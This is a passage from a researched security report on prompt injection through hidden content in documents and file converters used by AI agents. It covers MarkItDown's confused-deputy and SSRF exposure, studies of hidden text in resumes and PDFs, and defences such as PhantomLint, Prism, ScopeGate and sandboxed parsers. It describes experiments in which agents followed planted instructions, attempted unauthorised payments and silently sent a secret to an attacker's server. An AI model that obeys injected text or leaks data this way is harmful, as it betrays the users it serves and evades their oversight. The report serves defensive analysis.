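How well an agent resisted depended on how thoroughly it inspected the file. Coding agents are not safer as a group, since OpenAI's did much worse than its chat assistant. Li could see how the coding agents read each document because they show which tools they call. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on the text from a standard extraction. Claude Code and Antigravity usually unpacked the file and examined its parts, and Antigravity resisted as well as Claude Code despite using a smaller model.

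The outcome often depended on a single step. When Antigravity checked how a spreadsheet cell was formatted, it reported that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. But it never read the footer containing a safety limit, so it left the limit out of its answer in all ten trials. Claude Code found the footer every time but always reported the stored value from the spreadsheet.

The earlier studies also suggest that the ingestion path contributes to these failures. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, three Claude models of very different ability failed on the same 15 PDF gaps. GPT-5.4 failed on 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface but on 17 through Microsoft Azure. Liu and colleagues found that the web version of GLM 5.2 repeated planted content in five cases where its programming interface did not.

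The text a model receives can even depend on the converter's version. Pandoc 3.10 returned text placed outside the visible page, which version 3.8.3 had left out. An administrator who updates a converter to fix a security flaw may therefore also change what the model reads.

But the model still has some influence, particularly if it can decide what to look at. Li tested Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models. Every model started from the same kind of extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only that text and were wrong in every trial. Grok 4.6 also had the pages read as images and was never misled. The choice of model for an agent therefore partly determines how the agent ingests documents.

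### False facts and hidden instructions

All three studies planted false facts or removed true ones. None planted instructions, so their success rates don't measure how often a hidden command would steer an agent. According to the June paper, the same gaps could carry instructions, but whether a model would then obey them is a separate question. A model can refuse an instruction, but it has much less reason to reject a false invoice total, because using the total is part of the job.

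The distinction also matters for security tools. A false total would pass Siu and colleagues' test, as would a changed account number, because paying the invoice serves the user's task in both cases.

Hidden instructions appear in real documents. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) collected 113 files, mostly CVs and academic papers, containing instructions that a reader could not see. Most of the instructions in the CVs were to recommend the candidate. One web page contained an instruction to delete all data, and another contained an instruction to contact an outside server. A user who opened any of these files would have seen no sign of the instructions, but an agent with suitable tools might have carried them out.

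False facts seem to be far more common than hidden instructions, at least in job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1 percent contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. More than 90 percent of those hid only information, such as extra skills or invented experience. By the study's figures, roughly 140 resumes, or about one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

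Zhang and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, which is broader than the usual meaning of the term. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models commonly screened resumes. The share of resumes with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell. In one of the two datasets, the estimated monthly number of these resumes still kept growing because more people were applying.

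### Filtering the text

Filters that scan for suspicious instructions do poorly against false claims, because they can't distinguish a hidden list of skills from a visible one. Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all the resumes without hidden text.

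Other filters try to remove hidden text during extraction. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor that advertises this feature, blocked three of the eleven ways of hiding text in the June study and could do nothing about visible text that extracts as something else. The service behind Kimi K2.6 usually dropped whole hidden paragraphs but often let through a hidden fragment within a visible line, which can be enough to change an account number.

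Screening a file's structure is fast but can flag harmless files. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* describes a scanner that takes under 0.3 seconds per PDF and recognised all 25 gaps in the researchers' own test files. It also gave a high-confidence warning about fonts for nearly 7 percent of ordinary academic papers. The researchers checked 30 of these warnings by hand and found them all harmless.

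Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Office files. Sixteen of their 21 structures appeared in fewer than 2 percent of ordinary documents, so a warning about one of them could be useful. The other five included hidden columns and image descriptions, which are too common for their presence alone to be suspicious.

### Reading the page as an image

A model that reads only an image of each page can't receive text that isn't visible there. In the June study, none of the 25 PDF gaps worked on the web version of Gemini 3 in short documents or in documents of 40 and 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading images. At 120 pages, 21 of the gaps worked. The service had apparently switched to extracted text, probably to save money, without telling the user. An attacker who knew this could exploit those gaps by making the document longer.

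Giving the model both text and images is a weaker protection. OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs* describes an interface that does this for PDFs with GPT-4o and later models. Yet GPT-5.4 had the widest exposure of the seven services in June. If the interface already worked this way then, the model often relied on the text even though it had the images for comparison.

Many files never become images. OpenAI's guide says the interface extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files. Google's *Document understanding* warns that Gemini treats documents other than PDFs as plain text, without their charts or formatting. Where a user uploads a file can also matter. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the service reads both text and images from a PDF attached to a question, but only the text if the same PDF is among a project's files.

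### Comparing the two views

A more direct defence compares the extracted text with what a person would see. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages that resemble instructions to a model. It then renders the part of the page containing each passage as an image, runs text recognition on it and reports any words in the passage that don't appear in the image. It found the hidden instructions in all 113 real files and raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers.

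PhantomLint's perfect detection rate somewhat overstates how well it works, because Murray found most of the real files by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list. PhantomLint also ignores text that doesn't resemble an instruction, so it would miss a false invoice total or an invented qualification. It took 68 seconds on average to check an academic paper, which may be acceptable for a journal but not for an assistant that has to answer immediately.

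Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that can also catch hidden facts. The first checks properties such as text size and colour, then asks a language model about anything suspicious. It took about 1.4 seconds per resume, and 86 percent of its warnings were correct. The second gives a vision model the page images and the extracted text. It was right 93 percent of the time but took 25 seconds and cost 134 times as much. It sometimes reported visible text as hidden, and it often timed out on resumes longer than about 20 pages. Both detectors look for text that a person can't see, so neither is designed to notice a missing footer or a reversed clause.

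Li's defence, Prism, covers more kinds of difference. It applies the format's rules to work out what an office program would display, which takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't determine this, as with the order of text boxes on a slide, Prism renders the document with two programs and has a vision model read the results. This takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

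Prism corrected all five of Li's attacks and 28 further documents that used the same methods with different wording and values. The three models answered all 84 questions falsely when given text from ordinary extraction, and none falsely when given Prism's text. When used as a checker, Prism wrongly flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents.

These are good results, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence. The fast part of Prism doesn't yet cover the contents of PowerPoint files or the text in Excel charts, and it missed text too small to read. Prism also can't simply replace the extractor in a coding agent, because the agent chooses its own tools for opening files. Li suggests using Prism there as a checker. To avoid false alarms, the checker tolerates lines in an unusual order, so it misses some reversed clauses.

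Showing the model only what a person sees can also be a mistake. An accountant auditing a spreadsheet may want the agent to read its hidden sheets, and a speaker may want a summary of their notes. Liu and colleagues suggest that extractors record the source of each piece of text, so that a model could report that a figure is on a hidden sheet instead of presenting it as part of the page, but they have not built such a system.

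Comparing what the user sees with what the agent sees also can't catch an instruction in plain sight. People often ask for a summary because they don't want to read the document, so an attacker may not need to hide anything. Protection then depends on limiting what the agent may do after reading the document.

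## How does a coerced agent misuse a converter's authority?

An agent that has read a hostile document can do harm through any tool it holds. A file converter is useful to an attacker because it opens whatever its caller names. The document's author persuades the agent to ask the converter for something the author could not request directly. Researchers have demonstrated each half of this attack, most prominently with Microsoft's MarkItDown, and they disagree with Microsoft about whether the converter has a flaw.

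### Two deputies in a row

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains an instruction for the agent to convert a payroll spreadsheet from the shared folder and put the figures in its reply to the supplier. If the model follows it, the agent calls the converter with the spreadsheet's name, and the converter returns the text as it would for any other file.

| Program | What it acts on | What it checks | Outcome |
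|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The bookkeeper's request and the supplier's text, in one stream | Whether the converter is among its tools | It is |
| Converter | A file name from the agent | Whether it can read that kind of file | It can |
| Operating system | A request from a program in the bookkeeper's account | Whether the bookkeeper may open the spreadsheet | The bookkeeper may |

Every program here behaves as its developers intended, yet a supplier with no access to the payroll data receives it. At Tymshare, the user who wanted to overwrite the billing file gave its name to the compiler directly. Here the agent gives the converter the file name, and nothing in the call shows that the request came from the supplier, so the converter couldn't check the supplier's rights even if its developers wanted it to.

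### Whose permission should the system check?

Siu and colleagues write permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) is in R if a may access b. By their definition, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

One example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee gains the agent's privileges. The agent should act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

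That remedy doesn't protect the payroll spreadsheet, because the agent already has only the bookkeeper's permissions. The bookkeeper is allowed to read the spreadsheet, so the pair (bookkeeper, payroll) is in R and the definition doesn't apply. Siu and colleagues instead count this case as indirect prompt injection, since it meets both parts of their test. Sending the figures to the supplier would also break their data isolation rule, which requires permission for each flow of information from a source to a destination.

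Other researchers apply the name "confused deputy" to the injected file as well, and one rule can cover both cases if the system checks the rights of whoever originated the instruction:

(originator, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

When the employee asks for salaries, the originator is the user, and the rule matches the 2026 definition. If an invoice contains a request for the payroll, the originator is the supplier, who has no right to it. The rule also fits Hardy's compiler, where the originator was the user who typed the name of the billing file.

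Checking the supplier's own rights also helps with links. The formula for a secure action in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* lets outside text influence an action that serves the user's task, so a link to a delivery note could pass wherever it leads. Under the rule, the agent may fetch a public web page at the supplier's suggestion because anyone may fetch it, but it may not fetch from a server on the office network, which the supplier can't reach. A filter that blocks internal addresses approximates this rule without identifying who wrote the link.

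The rule is sometimes too strict. An invoice might refer to an earlier quotation that the bookkeeper saved in the shared folder. The bookkeeper may well want the agent to open that quotation, even though the supplier can't open it. The agent would then have to ask the bookkeeper, whose approval would make the bookkeeper the originator.

A bigger difficulty is identifying the originator. Siu and colleagues define one function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a given action, and another that traces each input to its source. They call these functions oracles, meaning ideal specifications that real systems can only approximate. When a model processes a request and a document together, it doesn't produce a reliable record of which sentence led to which tool call.

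### What MarkItDown opens

Microsoft's MCP server for MarkItDown gives agents a single tool. The tool takes one address, which can point to a web page or local file or contain the data itself, according to the package's PyPI page, *MarkItDown-MCP*. So an agent that needs the tool to convert one invoice can also use it to open any file in the account or fetch any page the machine can reach. The server has no login. By default, the agent's application starts it and communicates with it directly. It can also run as a web server, which normally accepts connections only from the same machine.

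OX Security tested the web version of the MarkItDown MCP server and reported the result to Microsoft on 8 December 2025. *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes how the company's researchers sent a request directly to the server and received the contents of a local file. The test involved no language model, so it demonstrated misuse of only the second deputy, the server. OX Security warned that a malicious program on a developer's machine could collect access keys and source code this way, and called the problem local privilege escalation.

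That label fits only some situations. A malicious program running under the developer's own account can usually open those files itself. MarkItDown gives it extra access if it runs under a different account, or in a sandbox that blocks file access but allows connections to other programs on the machine.

Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* reports a January 2026 finding by the security company BlueRock that MarkItDown would fetch any web address, including internal ones. On an Amazon server with the older version of the metadata service, a caller could use this to obtain the server's cloud credentials. Attackers have also tried to reach the metadata service through Pandoc. A bookkeeper's laptop would not normally have a cloud role to steal, but a rented server running a company's agents might.

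### Microsoft's two answers

Microsoft told OX Security that the tool was working as designed. It also pointed out that the default setting admits only local programs and that the documentation clearly states that the tool has no authentication.

It answered BlueRock's finding differently. According to Petri, a spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that there was no significant risk to customers, because a user would have to deliberately employ the feature "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns". The two answers are compatible only if the design permits every address and leaves the choice to the caller, which for an MCP server is an agent.

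Microsoft has since made its warnings plainer, but the tool still accepts the same addresses. Glama's *markitdown-mcp*, a directory page that reproduces a later version of the documentation, describes the server as meant for local use with "local trusted agents". It warns that any process or user on the machine can reach the web version, and that the tool can read any file its user can, or any data from the network. It suggests a container or virtual machine for more security. The documentation on PyPI includes none of these statements.

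Microsoft's position is sound for people converting their own files, because a converter has to open its user's documents and MarkItDown gives that user no new access. Microsoft also supplies a container image and recommends it for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. In the container, the tool can read only the local folders that the user shares with it.

The position is much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' documents, and reading them is a main reason to give an agent a converter. Each file such an agent opens can change whether it deserves trust. Accepting only local connections doesn't help, because the coerced agent is already on the machine and is allowed to connect. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a security company's account of several such cases, recommends this restriction, but it stops only outsiders who try to connect over the network. An injected instruction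 also doesn't require a user to do anything deliberately, since the bookkeeper asked only for a summary. The container protects files outside the shared folders, but the tool can still fetch web addresses from inside it.

Microsoft could have given MarkItDown a narrower default. Glama lists another document converter for agents that works only within a sandboxed directory, and a similar limit in MarkItDown would have inconvenienced few people. Another converter, all2md, blocks references to local files in the HTML documents it converts unless a developer permits them, although this restricts what a document can pull in, not which file a caller can name. Declining to call MarkItDown's behaviour a vulnerability is defensible by the usual test of whether a program raises anyone's privileges, but it is harder to defend shipping a tool for agents with no way to restrict which addresses it can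 open.

### Similar tools that received CVE numbers

The closest comparison is markdownify-mcp, an independent project that also converts files and web pages to Markdown for agents. It received CVE-2025-5273 for reading local files and CVE-2025-5276 for server-side request forgery (SSRF). Raul Onitza-Klugman of the security company Snyk found the SSRF flaw, according to Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025).

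*CVE-2025-5276* (2025), the copy of the entry published by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the chain of two deputies. A crafted prompt reaches the agent's application, which calls one of three conversion tools, and the tool fetches the attacker's address and returns the response. The entry scores the flaw 7.4 ("high") under CVSS version 3 and 6.9 ("medium") under version 4. Microsoft's converter will also fetch an address that an injected prompt led the agent to supply, so the difference in treatment reflects a judgement about responsibility more than a technical difference.

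GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) links to a change in the project's code but describes all versions as vulnerable, so it gives administrators no version to update to.

Other tools that fetch any address an agent supplies have received advisories. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81093* describes one that checked only for a well-formed URL, so it accepted the addresses of internal servers and the cloud metadata service. GitLab lists another, auth-fetch-mcp, which opens pages that require a login. Its description told models that they must use it for such pages, and the advisory warns that injected text could "trivially trigger" a call. Version 3.0.1 fixed that flaw. A tool's description is part of its design because it influences how readily a model uses the tool.

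Microsoft treated SSRF as a vulnerability in another MCP product. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) reports that Microsoft's March 2026 security updates covered CVE-2026-26118, which scored 8.8. Someone with few privileges could use that flaw to gain higher ones in Microsoft's cloud. MarkItDown and its caller normally share an account, so Microsoft applied the same test in both cases. The test considers the privileges of the program making the call but not those of the supplier, so a coerced agent passes it despite the supplier's lack of privileges.

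Several other organisations chose to fix the behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found SSRF in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city. The developers of Google's server, which connects agents to databases, added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against domain names that switch to an internal address after the check. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity score of 8.0.

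JPMorgan's case shows how easily a safe design can lose its protection when it is adapted. Its server had two tools for fetching documentation, one restricted to approved domains and one that fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake. The five cases support that prediction, but they don't show what share of MCP servers have the flaw.

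### How many MCP servers fetch any address?

BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers in early 2026 to estimate how many had server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws. *Old Bug, New Delivery* (2026), a Security Horror blog post, gives the share as 36.7 percent, or about 2,600 servers. Bishop Fox puts the number at 2,500.

Neither Petri nor Bishop Fox explains how BlueRock decided that a server was vulnerable. BlueRock publishes its ratings in the *MCP Trust Registry*, which lists the rules each server has broken. This suggests an automated scan. Such a scan can find a tool that accepts an address without an obvious check, but it would have more trouble establishing what the tool can reach once installed, because that depends on the network, the account and any cloud role. Many of these servers may run only on their developers' laptops.

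A later survey by the security company Trend Micro suggests how much an automated count can overstate the problem. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to look for flaws in more than 19,000 public MCP code repositories and found that only 4.1 percent of the flaws it identified were exploitable. The two companies may have used very different methods, so that percentage can't simply be applied to BlueRock's figure, but it is a good reason to read 36.7 percent as the share of servers that deserve a closer look.

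Other surveys also found many flaws, but their totals mix many kinds of tool, so they don't show how often a file converter is the weak point. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* catalogued 4,982 security issues in 2,259 servers, including SSRF, command injection and access to arbitrary files. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports a smaller set that researchers had verified in 118 servers.

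### What agent frameworks check before they run a tool

A converter that accepts any address would be less dangerous if the software around the model checked each call. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited three kits, and none of them checks the values in a call by default. A "capability gate" in the paper is a list of the tools an agent may call, unlike Hardy's capability, which is an unforgeable reference to one object.

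The audit covered the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. This check doesn't restrict which file the model can name, because any file's name has the right form. Developers can add a human approval step or their own checks.

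Mellafe Zuvic tested a simulated payment service using a prepared model output that contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default path made the change, and a separate test with LlamaIndex had the same result. These tests show how the frameworks handle such a request, but they don't measure how often a model would make one, because the output was fixed in advance.

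A companion benchmark measured how often each of 27 models attempted an unauthorised action when injected text presented the action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of work, did so in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for the 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from 100 percent for GPT-4o mini to zero for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

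The wording of the injected text made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted the action in 3 percent of trials when the text simply demanded it and in 46 percent when the text tied it to the task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28 percent to 100 percent, but Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24 percent to 4 percent. These percentages count attempts in a test environment with fake secrets and one author's scenarios, so they don't estimate how often real agents cause a breach.

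The paper also introduces ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. It refuses a call unless the tool is on the operator's list, restricted arguments have approved values, and any amount of money is under a ceiling. For some tools, it also requires a key that prevents accidentally repeated calls. The operator has to write this policy in advance from information the model can't influence. Otherwise, an injected instruction could change the rule along with the request.

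ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests are small and were designed by the program's author, but one of them exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number.

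ScopeGate's method suits payments better than file conversion. An operator can list a merchant's few payout accounts, but a bookkeeper converts new files every day. The operator could approve a folder instead, although ScopeGate's published procedure only tests whether a value is in an approved set. A folder rule would have to resolve each path to the actual file, and one of ImageMagick's policy checks failed at that step. Even a correct folder rule would allow the payroll request if the spreadsheet and the invoice were in the same folder.

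### Leaks that the user does not see

The bookkeeper might hope to notice a problem in the agent's answer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user would in *Silent Egress*. They built an assistant that automatically fetches any web page the user mentions and adds its title, description and text to the model's context. The context also contained a fake secret, and the assistant could make web requests. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send the secret to another server.

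The researchers varied where they placed the instruction on the page, whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the final answer looked normal.

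Asking for the whole secret worked in 238 of 240 runs, while asking for it in pieces worked in 185. The paper argues that splitting the secret makes each request look more innocent. Its measurements of this are doubtful because they show the secret as less likely to appear somewhere in the first three requests than in the first request alone, which is impossible under the paper's own definition.

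The researchers then tried several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Telling the model to treat web content as data | 67% |
| Marking outside content with tags | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Allowing requests only to listed domains | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious addresses | 0% |

The result for the list of allowed domains is the most convincing, because the list doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to send data through a permitted site. The filter for suspicious addresses recorded no leaks, but this is weaker evidence because it looked for words such as "collect", which the test server's address contained. Two filters that inspected the content of requests also recorded no leaks. With one of them, the model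 made no attempts, which is odd because the filter acts only after the model has made a request.

The experiment favoured the attacker. The secret was plainly visible to the model, the assistant had almost no safety instructions, and the only model tested was Qwen2.5 7B, small enough to run on a personal computer. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. In Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark, however, flagship models on average attempted far fewer unauthorised actions than cheaper ones, though some flagships did badly.

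This experiment is relevant to file converters, although it didn't use one, because tools such as MarkItDown also fetch web addresses. An administrator who restricts the agent's web tool to certain domains has to restrict the converter too. The experiment also shows a limit of asking users to approve each request. They would soon tire of it, and often couldn't tell whether a request described as a connection check was legitimate.

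### Demonstrations and real attacks

Most evidence for this kind of attack comes from demonstrations. Snyk Labs showed injected text making agents call vulnerable MCP tools in what it calls "real-world-style" scenarios, one of them in the code editor Cursor. For the SSRF flaw in markdownify-mcp, Snyk lists only a proof of concept and estimates the chance of exploitation at 0.03 percent.

*MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news summary of a study of MCP servers, describes the closest case to a full attack chain through a parser. A web-scraping tool fetched an attacker's page, a Markdown parser treated part of it as commands, and a third tool ran them. The summary calls this a real-world example, but it reads more like the researchers' own test than an attack on a victim.

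Criminals have also attacked MCP servers without having to persuade an agent. On 27 October 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, and read the session tokens that kept customers logged in. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects and went unnoticed until 4 November. In September, CISA listed an MCP flaw as exploited for the first time, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog* (2026). The flaw was a failed login check in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models.

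| Case | A converter misused its authority | Text persuaded an agent | Real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandoc and the metadata service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mittwald | No | No | Yes |
| LiteLLM | No | No | Yes |
| OX Security's test of MarkItDown | Yes | No | No |
| Mellafe Zuvic's payment test | No | Simulated | No |
| Lan and colleagues' experiment | No | Yes | No |

None of these cases combines all three, and OX Security, Snyk and the two 2026 papers don't document any real attack in which text in a file made an agent misuse a converter. Such attacks may have happened without anyone noticing. Wiz could spot the attacks on Pandoc because the requests were unusual for that program, but a converter that opens a spreadsheet on its user's machine leaves the same record whether the bookkeeper or the supplier wanted it opened.

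## How much does isolating the parser reduce the damage?

If the parser runs as a separate process with one open file and no network connection, an attacker who takes it over with a malicious document can steal almost nothing. Starting such a process takes about 5 to 200 milliseconds, depending on the method. The extracted text can still be false, and isolation fails if the agent can also call a converter outside the sandbox.

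### Two early designs

In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed PostScript files, pictures and videos to separate programs, much as agents now pass files to converters. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) argued in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* that nobody should trust these programs, because they were large and read data from strangers. Older versions of Ghostscript, one of their main examples, let a hostile document start other programs and read or write the user's files.

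Goldberg and colleagues dismissed rewriting every helper as "completely unrealistic", and thought that fixing flaws one at a time would fail for large programs. They built Janus, which watches an unmodified helper from a separate process, so a hostile document can't reach Janus's rules the way it can reach SAFER's. Janus checks the helper's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file, and allows only those that the policy explicitly permits.

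Their sample policy gave the helper one working folder, read access to a few shared files, and no network connection except to a filtered display. It also removed every environment variable it didn't list, which would have kept LibreOffice's 2024 link flaw from exposing passwords stored in those variables.

Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, compared with more than 60,000 in Ghostscript, so it was much easier to check for mistakes. In tests with seven PostScript files and nine videos, Janus caused no significant slowdown, partly because it checked each file when the helper opened it and let the many later reads and writes run at full speed.

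The other early design changes the program itself. OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers, needs root privileges for some tasks, so an error anywhere in the program could give an attacker control of the whole machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the program into a broker, which keeps the privileges, and a worker, which handles data from the network. The worker runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder. For anything else, it must send a request to the broker, which accepts a short list of requests at each stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other.

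The broker doesn't give the worker its secrets. OpenSSH, for example, has to sign data with a private key to prove the server's identity. The worker sends the broker the data and gets back a signature, but never has access to the key. If a worker needs a file or device that it can't open, the broker can open it and pass the worker a file descriptor.

After the split, 8,391 lines of code still ran with privileges, or 32 percent of the total including outside libraries. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25 percent. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000 new ones, and it had no measurable effect on speed.

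Provos and colleagues estimated that, with privilege separation, two-thirds of future programming errors in OpenSSH would give an attacker no extra privileges. The estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of five real flaws is better evidence. Privilege separation would have prevented an attacker from gaining root through any of them. Two of the flaws were unknown when privilege separation was built, and another was in the compression library zlib, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. OpenSSH now makes privilege separation mandatory, according to its README.

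A file converter should be easier to split than OpenSSH. It doesn't have to identify users or maintain a session, and usually needs only one document and somewhere to put the result.

### One conversion, step by step

Applied to the supplier's invoice, the design works like this:

1. The bookkeeper selects the invoice, and the broker opens that file for reading.
2. The broker starts a new worker that has no credentials or network access, a cleared set of environment variables and an empty temporary folder.
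3. The broker passes the worker the open file instead of its name.
4. The worker parses the invoice within fixed limits on time, memory and the number of processes. If it exceeds them, the broker stops it and reports a failure.
5. The worker sends the extracted text back through a pipe.
6. The broker accepts text only up to a maximum length, checks that it has the expected form, and labels it as coming from the supplier.
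7. The broker destroys the worker and its temporary folder.

The first step matters because a broker that opened any file the model named would be another confused deputy.

A program that isolates its parser must still check the parser's output, and this is harder than it sounds. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, isolated image, audio and video libraries inside Mozilla's browser. They made numerous mistakes where the browser received data from the isolated code, and found many of them only after building a tool. For example, if the browser uses a size reported by a compromised image decoder without checking it, it may write outside the memory set aside for the picture, giving the attacker control of the browser despite the sandbox.

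If the worker and broker share memory, a compromised worker can supply a harmless value and change it after the broker checks it but before the broker uses it. The broker should therefore copy the result into its own memory before checking it. A simple output format also helps, because the broker can easily limit and check plain text but would need another complicated parser to read a converted Word document.

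Destroying the worker after each document protects the next one. If one worker processed every supplier's invoices, a hostile file could take it over and then read or alter later invoices. Firefox applies the same principle to one of its font libraries by creating a new sandbox for each font instance.

### What a compromised converter can reach

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the bookkeeper's account can read 8,000 files in the shared folder, 3,000 personal files and 9,000 saved emails. It also holds logins for the mail server, the accounting system and a cloud storage service, plus a key for the language model. The office network has 15 internal servers. If an attacker uses a hostile invoice to take over the converter, they can reach the following:

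| | Converter with the agent's permissions | Converter as a separate worker |
|---|---|---|
| Private files | 20,000 | 1, the invoice |
| Credentials | 4 | 0 |
| Network destinations | 15 internal servers and the public internet | 0 |

The worker can read the invoice and its own program files and fonts. Reading the invoice gains an attacker nothing because the supplier wrote it, and the other files contain nothing private. Even if the administrator accidentally left a private file within reach, the worker would have no connection for sending it out. An attacker would have to put the file's contents in the extracted text and hope that the agent passed them on.

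These limits also reduce the damage from most converter flaws of recent years, including those that don't involve memory corruption. Without a network connection, Pandoc could not fetch an internal page for an iframe. A path traversal flaw like the one in unstructured could write only to the worker's temporary folder, which the broker deletes. An XML external entity could not disclose private files, because the worker would have access to none. The limits work even against flaws the administrator doesn't know about. To reach anything beyond them, the attacker also needs a flaw in the boundary around the worker.

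### Four kinds of boundary

Developers can build that boundary in several ways. The overheads below come from different tests, so they show rough scale but not an exact ranking.

| Method and example | Boundary | Reported cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call and file restrictions (Sandlock) | Rules enforced mainly by the computer's own Linux kernel | About 5 ms to start | The shared kernel, and memory through weak limits |
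| WebAssembly (RLBox in Firefox) | Memory checks compiled into a library | 3% slower page loads and 25% more memory, in an earlier version | The surrounding program, if it checks results badly |
| Container with a second kernel layer (Dangerzone) | gVisor, which stands between the converter and the Linux kernel | About 200 ms to start gVisor | gVisor and whatever it uses of the Linux kernel |
| MicroVM (SideKernel) | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | About 100 ms to start a similar system | The virtual machine software, and any shared folders or connections |

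The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a program inside a container may be able to escape by exploiting a kernel flaw.

#### System-call and file restrictions

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes a descendant of Janus built for AI agents. It combines two Linux features. Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. A small supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which server it is trying to contact. Sandlock needs no root privileges but requires Linux 6.12 or later.

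On Wang and Zheng's test machine, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and 44 times as long in Docker, the most common container system. A database ran at essentially full speed in Sandlock. Sandlock passed all ten tests of its restrictions, but these were simple checks that it allowed permitted actions and blocked forbidden ones, and none was an attempt to break out. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

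Sandlock can connect several processes with different permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a process reads a private data file and sends the contents through a pipe to another process that can't open the file's folder. This resembles the broker and worker in the invoice example. Wang and Zheng also suggest that an MCP server could put each tool call in its own sandbox, which would suit a converter such as MarkItDown.

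The paper does not cover attacks on the kernel, and it recommends a microVM for services that run hostile programs for many customers. Sandlock's memory limit is meant mainly to stop accidental overuse, because a program can use some memory without the supervisor counting it. An administrator who expects files designed to exhaust a server's memory should also set a limit in the kernel.

#### WebAssembly

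RLBox isolates a library without moving it to another process. The compiler adds checks that confine the library to its own block of memory. RLBox also marks every value from the library as "tainted", and the program won't compile if it uses a tainted value unsafely before a developer's code has checked it. RLBox can't verify that this code is correct. Narayan and colleagues also leave out side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

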